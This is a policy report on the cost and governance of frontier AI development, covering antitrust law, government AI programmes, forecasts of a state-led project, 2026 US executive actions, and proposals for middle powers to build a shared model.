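American competition law is fairly lenient toward joint research. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals fix prices or divide up customers, courts condemn the agreement without asking whether anyone benefited, but for joint research they weigh the harm to competition against the gains. Congress confirmed this approach in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, three years before SEMATECH began, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Companies that notify the authorities of their venture generally pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they later lose a private lawsuit over it. The protection does not cover exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the research does not require.

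The European Union exempts joint research from its ban on anticompetitive agreements under certain conditions. Participants must generally have access to the results, and those that compete with each other must have a combined market share of no more than 25%. A venture between leading AI developers might exceed that limit, depending on how regulators define the market. It could still be legal, but the companies would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm.

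Two developers could therefore jointly pay for a new cooling system or a test for dangerous capabilities with little legal risk. Sharing a data centre is riskier, because each might learn when the other plans a large training run and how fast its sales are growing. If they used the arrangement to agree on prices, or on which of them would sell to banks and which to hospitals, they would be running a cartel.

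An agreement to hold back better technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. The companies had met to discuss systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, and agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. This was the first time the Commission had found a cartel that concerned only technical development.

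AI developers that agree to delay a model would also be limiting competition over technology, even if they do so for safety. American law has no general exception for safety agreements, and the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In a 2026 paper, CNAS asks policymakers to define how much concentration is acceptable in AI and when developers may share information and coordinate on safety. Without such guidance, developers that want to delay a model together have to judge for themselves whether a court would accept the delay as a safety measure or treat them as a cartel.

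## Are governments likely to fund or run frontier AI themselves?

According to the cost argument, states will step in when companies can no longer pay for frontier AI. Companies could still pay in late 2026, so a government would need another reason to build its own frontier model. People who predict or call for a government project usually cite danger or rivalry with other states. The largest states could afford one, but so far they have mostly paid for computing that researchers and start-ups share. The US government became more involved in 2026, but through tests and voluntary agreements.

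### What could a state afford?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual models for a national AI project. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service put their total costs at $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 prices, or about $34 billion and $150 billion in 2026 prices. The Planetary Society's figure for Apollo is roughly twice as high, because it counts more of the program's spending and adjusts for inflation with an index of aerospace costs. In its most expensive year, each project took about 0.4% of US output, less than half the 1% that Carey assumed in 2018.

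| Spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total in 2026 prices | $34 billion |
| Apollo, total in 2026 prices | $150 billion |
| 0.4% of current US output | $125 billion a year |
| All US federal research and development | $200 billion a year |
| National Science Foundation, whole budget | $9 billion a year |
| R&D compute of a frontier developer | $12–18 billion a year |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at its late-2026 pace | $39 billion a year |
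| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | $777 billion |

Anthropic now spends more on computing in a year than the Manhattan Project cost in total. If the US government spent 0.4% of US economic output on AI, it would still outspend any single developer, and even OpenAI and Anthropic together, whose combined compute costs about $90 billion a year. Matching the hyperscalers' combined spending would take a much larger effort, of the kind governments have made in wartime. The United States spent more than a third of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War, and no company could raise money on that scale.

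A new government project would also start without computing capacity. A year of spending at Apollo's peak rate, $125 billion, would buy about 3.3 gigawatts at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so the US government would need at least a year and a half of spending at that rate to match one of them, and about two years to build the sites. To move faster, it would have to use data centres that companies already own.

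For a country with an economy of about $4 trillion, such as Britain or India, 0.4% of output is $16 billion, roughly enough to rent one frontier developer's R&D compute for a year. If the cost of staying at the frontier kept rising 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, the same share of output would cover less than half the cost the following year.

Ordinary government research budgets are much too small to fund frontier AI. The National Science Foundation, which funds American university research in most sciences, probably spends less in total than a leading developer spends on R&D compute. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) counted 51 notable machine learning models from industry in 2023, 15 from universities and two from governments. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips and Meta announced that it would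 buy 350,000.

Another weakness of the comparison with past megaprojects is that AI developers already have paying customers. Atomic bombs and trips to the Moon had no commercial market, so governments had to pay for them. A government might still want a model for purposes no customer pays for, but it does not have to create the industry.

### What do governments pay for now?

| Programme | Public money | Status | Aim |
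|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Over $320 million in its first funding round | Launched November 2025 | AI for scientific research |
| US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years proposed | Pilot opened January 2024 | Computing for academics |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion, including private money | Announced February 2025 | Sites large enough to train big models |
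| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | Approved March 2024 | Cheap computing and Indian-language models |
| China's AI industry fund | About $8 billion | Set up January 2025 | Investment in AI companies |
| China's third chip fund | About $47 billion | Set up May 2024 | Domestic chip production |

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order provided no dedicated funding. The Department of Energy announced the first $320 million the following month, about 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's prices. The department is linking its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, where scientists can train specialised models and use AI agents to run experiments. It signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so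 it expects to use private frontier models.

Even so, the laboratories may soon have enough chips for a large training run. In October 2025 the department announced plans to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six weeks, but only if nobody else used it. The department planned it for many scientific users, and the department would still lack the experiments and staff that make up most of a developer's costs.

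The National AI Research Resource gives academics computing time and data, much of it donated by companies. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is less than Grok 4's final training run cost. A smaller American grant does pay for training language models. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which develops fully open models for scientists.

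The European programme comes closest to the frontier. The European Commission wants four or five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, where European developers could train very large models. Five such sites, equipped with Blackwell chips, would have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, less than xAI's Colossus 2 alone. The €20 billion would pay for roughly 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but its planned formal call slipped into 2026. The programme would provide computing power without commissioning a particular model, so Europe would still need a developer able to use it.

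India's AI mission is less ambitious but does commission models. It subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips and chose several start-ups to build models that work well in Indian languages. It allotted the first, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months, which is about 18 million chip-hours, or 7% of Grok 4's total. A training run of that size can produce a useful national model, but not one that competes with the latest American systems.

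China puts far more public money into chips than into models. The AI fund's $8 billion is almost forty times what Z.ai spends on R&D compute in a year ($216 million), so the state could easily have financed a developer of that size itself. It has left most model development to companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, although local government funds have bought shares in some developers. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips because the United States restricts exports. A larger training budget would not fix that shortage, so the emphasis on chip production makes sense for a state that wants its companies to catch up.

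### What might bring a state in?

*AI and Geopolitics*, a 2023 RAND paper, describes a scenario in which the US government takes over AI development because it fears a catastrophe, not because companies run out of money. The government takes control of data centres, algorithms and talent through nationalisation and regulation. Pavel, Ke and colleagues expect other governments to respond by starting their own programmes, which could lead to an arms race.

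Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) makes a similar case. It compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control but notes that people have demanded it in every major technological revolution, for reasons of safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing. If those are the motives, a fall in training costs would not end the demand for state control.

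Costs could still lead a government to fund frontier AI through a bailout. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warns of a taxpayer-backed bailout in 2027. He points to the cloud company CoreWeave, which has about $50 billion of debt and some bonds yielding almost 18%. Those yields are far above the 5.75% to 8.5% that Anthropic's chip lenders accepted, so investors see a risk of default. His column is opinion, and trouble at one heavily indebted supplier does not mean that developers will need public money.

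Rescuing a company also differs from running a frontier project. The US government took a stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG in 2008 and had sold its whole stake by the end of 2012. A government that rescued a cloud company might have a claim on its data centres while OpenAI and Anthropic still decided what to train there.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He expected AI systems to be able to do AI researchers' work by about 2027. Large numbers of copies would then make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less, producing systems far more capable than people. Any state that had those systems could gain a decisive military advantage.

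He argued that a start-up could neither protect such a system from foreign spies nor be trusted to command it. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, as quoted by IAPS. He thought officials in Washington would become frightened in 2026 or 2027, and that the leading developers would then join the project more or less voluntarily. He also expected companies to finance enormous clusters themselves, so his prediction doesn't depend on their running out of money.

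Each step might happen without leading to the next. Officials could accept that AI is vital to national security and still decide that it is enough to inspect private models, buy them or restrict their export. The US government buys fighter jets from Lockheed Martin without owning the company, and it depends on private companies for much of the cloud computing its agencies use.

Governments might also act too late for the prediction to hold. The first AI system that frightens officials enough to act might already be able to do AI research. By then, other developers might have similar models and enough chips to carry on if the state seized one company. A government would have more time if that system could do many ordinary jobs but still needed people to improve it.

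High training costs can make it easier for a government to control frontier AI, even when companies pay for all of the training. If the next system needed a $100 billion cluster, a government could stop private attempts by controlling a small number of data centres and chip factories, whereas at $1 billion there would be too many possible builders to watch.

### The 2025 forecasting workshop

IAPS ran a three-hour workshop to estimate the probability of a government project. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA or the public-sector divisions of AI companies. They forecast who would build the first AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI methods ten times faster, assuming it would be built in the United States by the end of 2035.

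A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquired the finished model so that it could decide how to use it. A project did not count if the White House could halt a company's training run but let the company keep and deploy the result, or if a law made a company hand over a copy of a model it had developed on its own.

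Participants first gave their own estimates. They then saw each other's forecasts and data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five overlapping groups.

| Group of past innovations | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US output | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| Technologies that spread through the whole economy | 40% |
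| Earlier AI developments | 23% |

A simple statistical model that treated the groups as equally informative gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, usually only slightly. Their final average was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave 13% for a similar question.

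Megaprojects, defined here by a yearly cost of at least 0.1% of US output, offer the best support for the idea that high costs lead governments to get involved. But that threshold is now about $31 billion, and Anthropic's privately funded spending on compute and infrastructure has already passed it. Frontier AI is a megaproject by this measure, but it has not become a government project. The record of earlier AI developments seems a better guide to whether governments will fund or run frontier AI, though it comes from years when models were cheap.

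| Form of project | Forecast | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium led by the government | 14% | Uses several companies' expertise without picking a winner | Rivalry between the companies |
| Single private contractor | 9% | The company gains money and some legal protection | Congress may be slow to fund it |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Could hire staff if the state banned private work | Far behind in computing and talent |
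| Nationalised company | 4% | A disaster might call for fast action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A quick response if a military rival pulled ahead | Companies are already trying to build the system |

Participants mostly saw cost as a reason against a government project. They doubted that Congress would approve the budgets needed to compete with frontier companies, and one noted that a consortium might need only coordination. Their main reason for a project was national security, above all competition with China. IAPS calls financial considerations "double-edged" because a major security shock could make the government willing to spend more than private industry.

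If a government-led project succeeded, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplied by the 34%, that gives about a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project. Participants thought a national security agency would be a natural choice to run a project launched for national security reasons. However, the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and military control might exclude the many foreign researchers whom AI companies employ.

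Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence about an event up to ten years away, and their views barely converged after discussion. The strict definition also excludes some of the more likely outcomes. Three participants thought the government would probably acquire an advanced system only after a company had built it, which would give the state great power over AI but would not count towards the 34%.

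### What Washington did in 2026

These forecasts faced their first real test in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the administration's response would have made vetting before release mandatory. The version Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary and specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

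Under the order, security agencies set a secret test of hacking ability. If a model exceeds the threshold, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). An official later said the administration had finalised the framework, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

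This arrangement meets neither of the workshop's conditions, since the developer decides on training and keeps the model. It does affect the terms of access, because participating developers can choose their trusted partners together with the government. According to Mondaq, the order gives no criteria for the choice. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies they were in conflict with.

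Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before it released Mythos Preview, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* presents the dispute as a sign that the government is ready to apply pressure. A company that depends on federal business may therefore find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

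On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside auditor, and makes an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord is not a law and sets no common test. It names no government auditor, so the companies still choose who inspects them.

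Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief fits the prediction that security concerns would lead the government to get involved. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and he rejected calls for a pause.

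But the force coordinates federal policy and will not act as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, so the report should be due around the start of February 2027. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes that task force's work as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American AI from misuse.

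Horowitz cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production, to pressure Nvidia's board. Trump later raised the idea of a federal stake in the company. This is weak evidence that the government will start its own AI project, because the dispute was over who would run Nvidia, and Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models. But it does suggest that the administration might intervene in a company it considers vital, despite its dislike of regulation.

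By December 2026 the US government had announced no project to build and acquire a frontier model. Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would become much more worried about AI around this time, but the administration responded by asking companies for access and promises. His prediction of such a project could still come true, because his window runs to the end of 2028. A project started in 2027 would struggle to build its own data centres by then, so it would almost certainly have to take in existing companies and their machines.

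The developers themselves asked for more government power. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objected that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules but start-ups could not. If Congress adopted all of Amodei's proposals, the government could stop a training run but would have no right to the finished model, which companies would still pay for.

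## Could several countries build a frontier model together?

The United States could afford its own frontier project. Middle powers (countries with large economies but far less computing power than the United States or China) could not keep up with the rising cost for long. The claim that AI is becoming too expensive therefore applies most directly to them, and several groups have drawn up plans for these countries to build a frontier model together.

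### Sharing the cost of training

An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing the book takes the same effort however many people read it, while the printing bill depends on the number of copies. Countries that train a model together can split the cost of training, and each pays only for the inference its own people use.

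If the members spend *F* a year on development, and member *i* pays a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of that and uses *q*<sub>i</sub> units of inference at a cost of *c* each, then

cost to member *i* = *s*<sub>i</sub>*F* + *cq*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose development costs $15 billion a year, the middle of the range for a frontier developer's R&D compute, and a country's own inference costs another $2 billion. A country building alone would pay $17 billion a year. If ten countries of the same size split the development cost equally, each would pay $3.5 billion, including the $2 billion for inference, which pooling does not reduce.

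In the OECD.AI article's projection, the leading training run costs $0.5 billion in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure is close to the $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion that published growth rates imply. The leading computing cluster costs $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These cluster figures are already too low, since Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion. Both series leave out the experiments that use most of a developer's R&D compute.

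### Four proposals

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make the projection in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative. They think middle powers must choose between relying on American or Chinese models, which those states can restrict, and falling behind without them. Public AI wants to combine existing national laboratories and companies into one business modelled on Airbus.

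Leicht (2026) proposes a more expensive plan in *The Moonshot*, written just after the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. Leicht says Washington acted for domestic security reasons and hardly considered the allies it cut off. The fourth proposal keeps the United States in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies.

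| | Abecassis and colleagues | Public AI | Leicht | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries with AI talent and computing but too little scale to go it alone | Ten named countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain, and others | The EU, Canada and Australia, with others invited | The United States and allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth |
| Budget | No total; $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028 | $150,000 for a pilot; $2 billion for a leading model | $500 billion over four years | Hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030 |
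| Computing | Members' public machines, including the EU gigafactories | Public machines that members are already buying | About 3 million new chips, using 5–6 gigawatts | New clusters in the United States |
| Decisions | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | Commercial managers, with no permanent national quotas | Founders run the company; each state appoints a senior liaison | The US government decides after consulting allies |
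| Access to the model | Guaranteed to members, probably by licence | Each national body owns its adapted version | Members first, then countries that pay for access | Through a central service, or weights held by licensed bodies |

Abecassis and colleagues count on the five planned EU gigafactories. If these worked as a single machine, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days. Staying at the frontier would be harder. The gigafactory budget would buy 0.6 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, that would provide about $5 billion worth of computing a year, roughly a third of what a frontier developer needs for R&D. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would probably have to invest significantly more to keep up.

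Public AI suggests starting with a pilot of ten people, three months and 100,000 chip-hours, about 1/2,500 of the chip-hours used to train Grok 4. The pilot would adapt existing open models and test whether anyone wants the product. Its $2 billion figure for a leading model is a reasonable price for one final training run, but a developer spends several times that each year on R&D compute.

Leicht gives the most detailed budget. It allocates $275 billion to $300 billion to chips and data centres, $65 billion to staff, $25 billion to buying existing AI companies, and $25 billion to renting computing and converting public supercomputers. Power supply and the use of foreign AI agents add about $16 billion. The remaining $80 billion is meant to maintain voters' support through energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people the project harms.

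At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. That is a slightly larger share than the Manhattan Project or Apollo took of US output in its most expensive year, and the annual cost is two and a half times what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. The price of the data centres looks high but plausible. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $190 billion to $228 billion, and Leicht adds a premium because the project would lack experience and would be buying in a crowded market. Some of the staff costs are less convincing. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but over four years their pay would total only $3 billion to $5 billion.

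Belfield based his figures on cost trends up to 2024. He forecast that training runs around 2025 would cost $100 million to $1 billion, which fits Grok 4. He expected runs around 2028 to use a cluster with a million H100 chips, but Colossus 2 already has the computing power of 1.5 million. He proposes that the partners begin with one pilot cluster and decide every year or two whether to pay for the next, so that no government has to commit the whole sum at the start.

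### Who would pay, and who would vote?

None of the four plans contains a finished voting formula. Belfield lists the main options: consensus, one vote per state, and a mix of equal votes and votes based on contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund.

If six countries shared the $15 billion a year in proportion to national income, each would pay 0.075% of its income. Incomes are rounded to the nearest half-trillion dollars. The last column shows each country's share of the votes if half are divided equally and half in proportion to contributions.

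| Member | National income | Yearly payment | Votes if equal | Votes by contribution | Votes if mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | $3.75 billion | 16.7% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Japan | $4.5 trillion | $3.38 billion | 16.7% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | $3.00 billion | 16.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| France | $3.5 trillion | $2.63 billion | 16.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Canada | $2.5 trillion | $1.88 billion | 16.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
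| Sweden | $0.5 trillion | $0.38 billion | 16.7% | 2.5% | 9.6% |

With equal votes, France, Canada and Sweden could together block any decision while paying less than a third of the cost. If votes were proportional to contributions, the three could not block a decision on their own, and Sweden would rarely affect the outcome. The mixed rule gives small members some protection, but Germany's share of the votes would be smaller than its share of the cost.

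If the United States joined on the same terms, its income of about $31 trillion would give it 61% of the votes by contribution. The other six would pay less than half as much but could not outvote it. Belfield thinks the United States would refuse any rule that let allies outvote it anyway, so their influence would come from being consulted and being free to leave.

If votes in Leicht's project followed income, the EU would dominate it in the same way, because its economy is about five times as large as Canada's and Australia's combined. That would not necessarily give one government control, since EU members would first have to agree among themselves.

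### Lessons from CERN, Airbus and Intelsat

Twelve European states founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has no more votes than countries that pay less than 1%. Members accept equal voting partly because CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work, so a state that loses a vote still gets the results.

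A frontier model would be harder to share on those terms. Belfield points out that its military and intelligence uses make it a strategic asset, unlike the results of particle physics. If the members published the weights, they would no longer need to argue over access, but rivals could use the model too. If they kept the weights secret, each vote would matter more, and large contributors would be less willing to accept equal votes. CERN is also much cheaper, with a yearly budget about a tenth of what a frontier developer spends on R&D compute.

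Airbus began as a partnership between French and German manufacturers, which Spanish and British companies later joined. Governments funded each aircraft's development with loans to be repaid from sales. According to Public AI, France took the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Each partner both owned part of Airbus and supplied it, so it had reason to protect its own factories and keep its costs secret. In 2001 the partnership became a single company under one management. The French and German states each still own about a tenth of the parent company.

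For AI, the Airbus arrangement would give governments shares in a business, with voting rights and a claim on its profits, while managers chose the product. Leicht proposes this, and would bar members from selling their shares early, so that a country that left would lose its investment. Airbus's division of labour would suit AI less well, because training a model doesn't divide into separate parts as an aircraft does into wings and fuselages, and members would probably compete to host the data centres. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want fewer core facilities than member states, and Public AI rules out permanent national quotas.

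The satellite organisation Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964, tied votes to investment. Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the votes and managed the satellites. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the system and capped any one member at 40% of the votes on the governing board. As other countries used the system more, they had to invest more and gained votes. By the 1980s, Comsat's share had fallen to about a quarter.

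A joint AI project could copy this by adjusting each member's contribution every year to match its share of inference. A country whose hospitals and companies used the model heavily would then pay a larger share of the training costs and have more say in the next model. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN's contributions as their precedent, but they suggest giving members access and licensing rights in proportion to what they contribute, which is closer to Intelsat.

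Intelsat also shows that a dominant founder can give up its majority. But the United States did so for a service that its partners needed to connect to, and it has less reason to do the same with a model it can build alone.

### Can governments decide quickly enough?

Several multinational projects have been slow. Public AI mentions the fusion reactor ITER and the European navigation system Galileo, both delayed by funding problems, and the European cloud project Gaia-X. To avoid similar delays, proposals for a shared AI project would keep governments out of daily decisions. Abecassis and colleagues would give appointed leaders operational freedom, while Leicht would let the founders control the company and have each government work through a senior official, or "project czar".

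That could speed up the research, but it wouldn't settle the questions governments care about most, such as where to build, who may use the model and whether to pay for the next cluster. If founders can ignore governments on these points, they have a great deal of power over public money; otherwise, they will have to wait for an agreement.

### Could the project hire enough people?

Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They think many would return for a public project with good pay and enough computing power. The figure includes people born in those other countries who now work for American companies, so it measures how many researchers the project might approach. Citations also don't show who knows how to manage a large training run. They also note that Meta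 appears to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite its computing power and data, partly because it lacked leading researchers.

Leicht wants most of the technical staff to come from frontier developers because those hires would bring unpublished methods. He warns that this may stop working as developers restrict what each employee knows. AI coding agents now do much of the work at frontier developers, and a new project would start without its own. Leicht budgets $3 billion to buy access to foreign agents for the first 18 months, which would leave the project dependent on the companies it was trying to catch up with.

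### What if Washington stopped selling the chips?

Under the plans that exclude the United States, members would still need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues rate their proposed partnership as the only option that both protects sovereignty and reaches the frontier, but they say in their notes that it assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by US companies. Even if members owned the data centres and held the weights, the US government could still decide whether they got the chips to train their next model.

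The United States also depends on other countries for AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold such supplies if the US government blocks their access to the chips. He expects Nvidia, which would lose both sales and supplies, to argue the members' case with the government.

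The threat would work slowly, however. A ban on chip sales would immediately stop a new project from expanding, but factories that already have ASML's machines could keep making chips for American customers for some time. Leicht calls the plan "a highly risky bet" because Europe would use up influence that could instead help it secure access to American models.

The United States could also offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they left. For this reason Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members, and he wants the others to commit most of their money, staff and sites irrevocably. But a government would need great confidence in the project to give up the option to withdraw before seeing a model. American pressure would be less of a problem in Belfield's partnership, because the United States would already have most of what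 it wanted.

### Would the model be out of date on arrival?

The governments behind Airbus agreed in 1969 to develop its first aircraft, the A300, and airlines began flying it in 1974. If frontier training costs kept rising 2.4-fold a year, they would rise about 80-fold over five years. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years. Costs would rise six- to twelvefold in that time at the published rates.

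His plan would provide 5 to 6 gigawatts after four years, about as much as outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have by the end of 2026. If those companies only doubled their capacity every two years, each would have four times as much as the project by the time it was finished. Leicht argues that the project would need less computing because it would have few customers at first. But inference accounted for about 40% of Anthropic's estimated compute spending in 2025, so having fewer customers would narrow the gap without closing it.

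Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could be useful without leading. It could pursue new methods and reliability, which banks, hospitals and governments may value more than the highest benchmark scores. Its members would also gain bargaining power, skilled staff and data centres, even if it did not catch up with the leaders. At published rates of progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be less than a year behind.

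Leicht rejects this as a reason to spend so much. If American companies keep selling their best models, he argues, middle powers would do better to buy them. If Washington restricts those models because they have become vital to security, he says, a model some months behind would not protect anyone. His argument is strongest for military uses and cyber defence, where an opponent may have the newer system. It is weaker for public services, which need access that no supplier can cut off more than they need the latest model. However, open-weight models can meet much of that need at lower cost.

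Leicht does not expect governments to adopt his plan. He presents it partly to show what sovereignty would cost, and would rather they negotiate for access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also sets a more modest goal. It argues that middle powers can preserve some choice over their technology by working together, even though none can match the United States or China alone.

### What had governments agreed by December 2026?

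The international agreements of 2026 dealt mostly with rules and supply chains. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a body for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for mandatory testing, common standards and possibly a new institution under the United Nations. The signatories included the leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia and the president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of Britain or France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Many of the signatories would be natural members of a joint project, but in the statement they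 call for control over other people's models and do not propose building one of their own.

Canada has gone further in its public statements. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

A month later, nine countries, including Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The declaration sets up working groups on supply chains, security and AI adoption. It does not stop its signatories from building a model together, but countries that tie their chip supplies more closely to Washington would find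 it harder to threaten to withhold them. This would apply to Australia, one of Leicht's three founding members, and, if it signs, to the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

None of these agreements funds a shared frontier model. The EU does fund a joint language model, OpenEuroLLM, which about twenty universities, companies and computing centres are building for European languages. Its budget is about €37 million, less than a tenth of what Grok 4's final training run cost.

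## Does an AI system paid for by the public belong to the public?

The last premise of the cost argument is that a system the public pays for belongs to the public. It combines four claims:

1. The public pays for the system.
2. Whoever pays for a system owns it.
3. Whatever the state owns, the public owns.
4. Ownership gives people access to the system or a say in its development.

The public can fund, own, use or control an AI system without doing all four. A ministry can pay for a model that its contractor owns. A state can own a model and keep it secret. Citizens can own part of an AI company through a public fund and still have no vote on which models it trains.

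### When does the public pay?

A government agency that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff is a customer and doesn't acquire any part of the model. A government that provides grants or subsidized computing is a sponsor, usually alongside private investors. The public pays the full cost only when the state commissions a whole model, and the models states have commissioned so far are much smaller than frontier ones.

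Most public support for AI is therefore partial, which makes the second claim hard to apply. If a government covers a tenth of a start-up's costs by lending it chips, it could reasonably ask for a tenth of the shares, free use of the model, or no return beyond a healthier local industry.

### What does American law give the payer?

The answer depends first on who builds the system. In the United States, work that federal employees produce as part of their official duties has no domestic copyright, which is why anyone may reprint a NASA photograph. The same would apply to training software written by federal staff. But the agency would not have to publish the software and could classify it instead.

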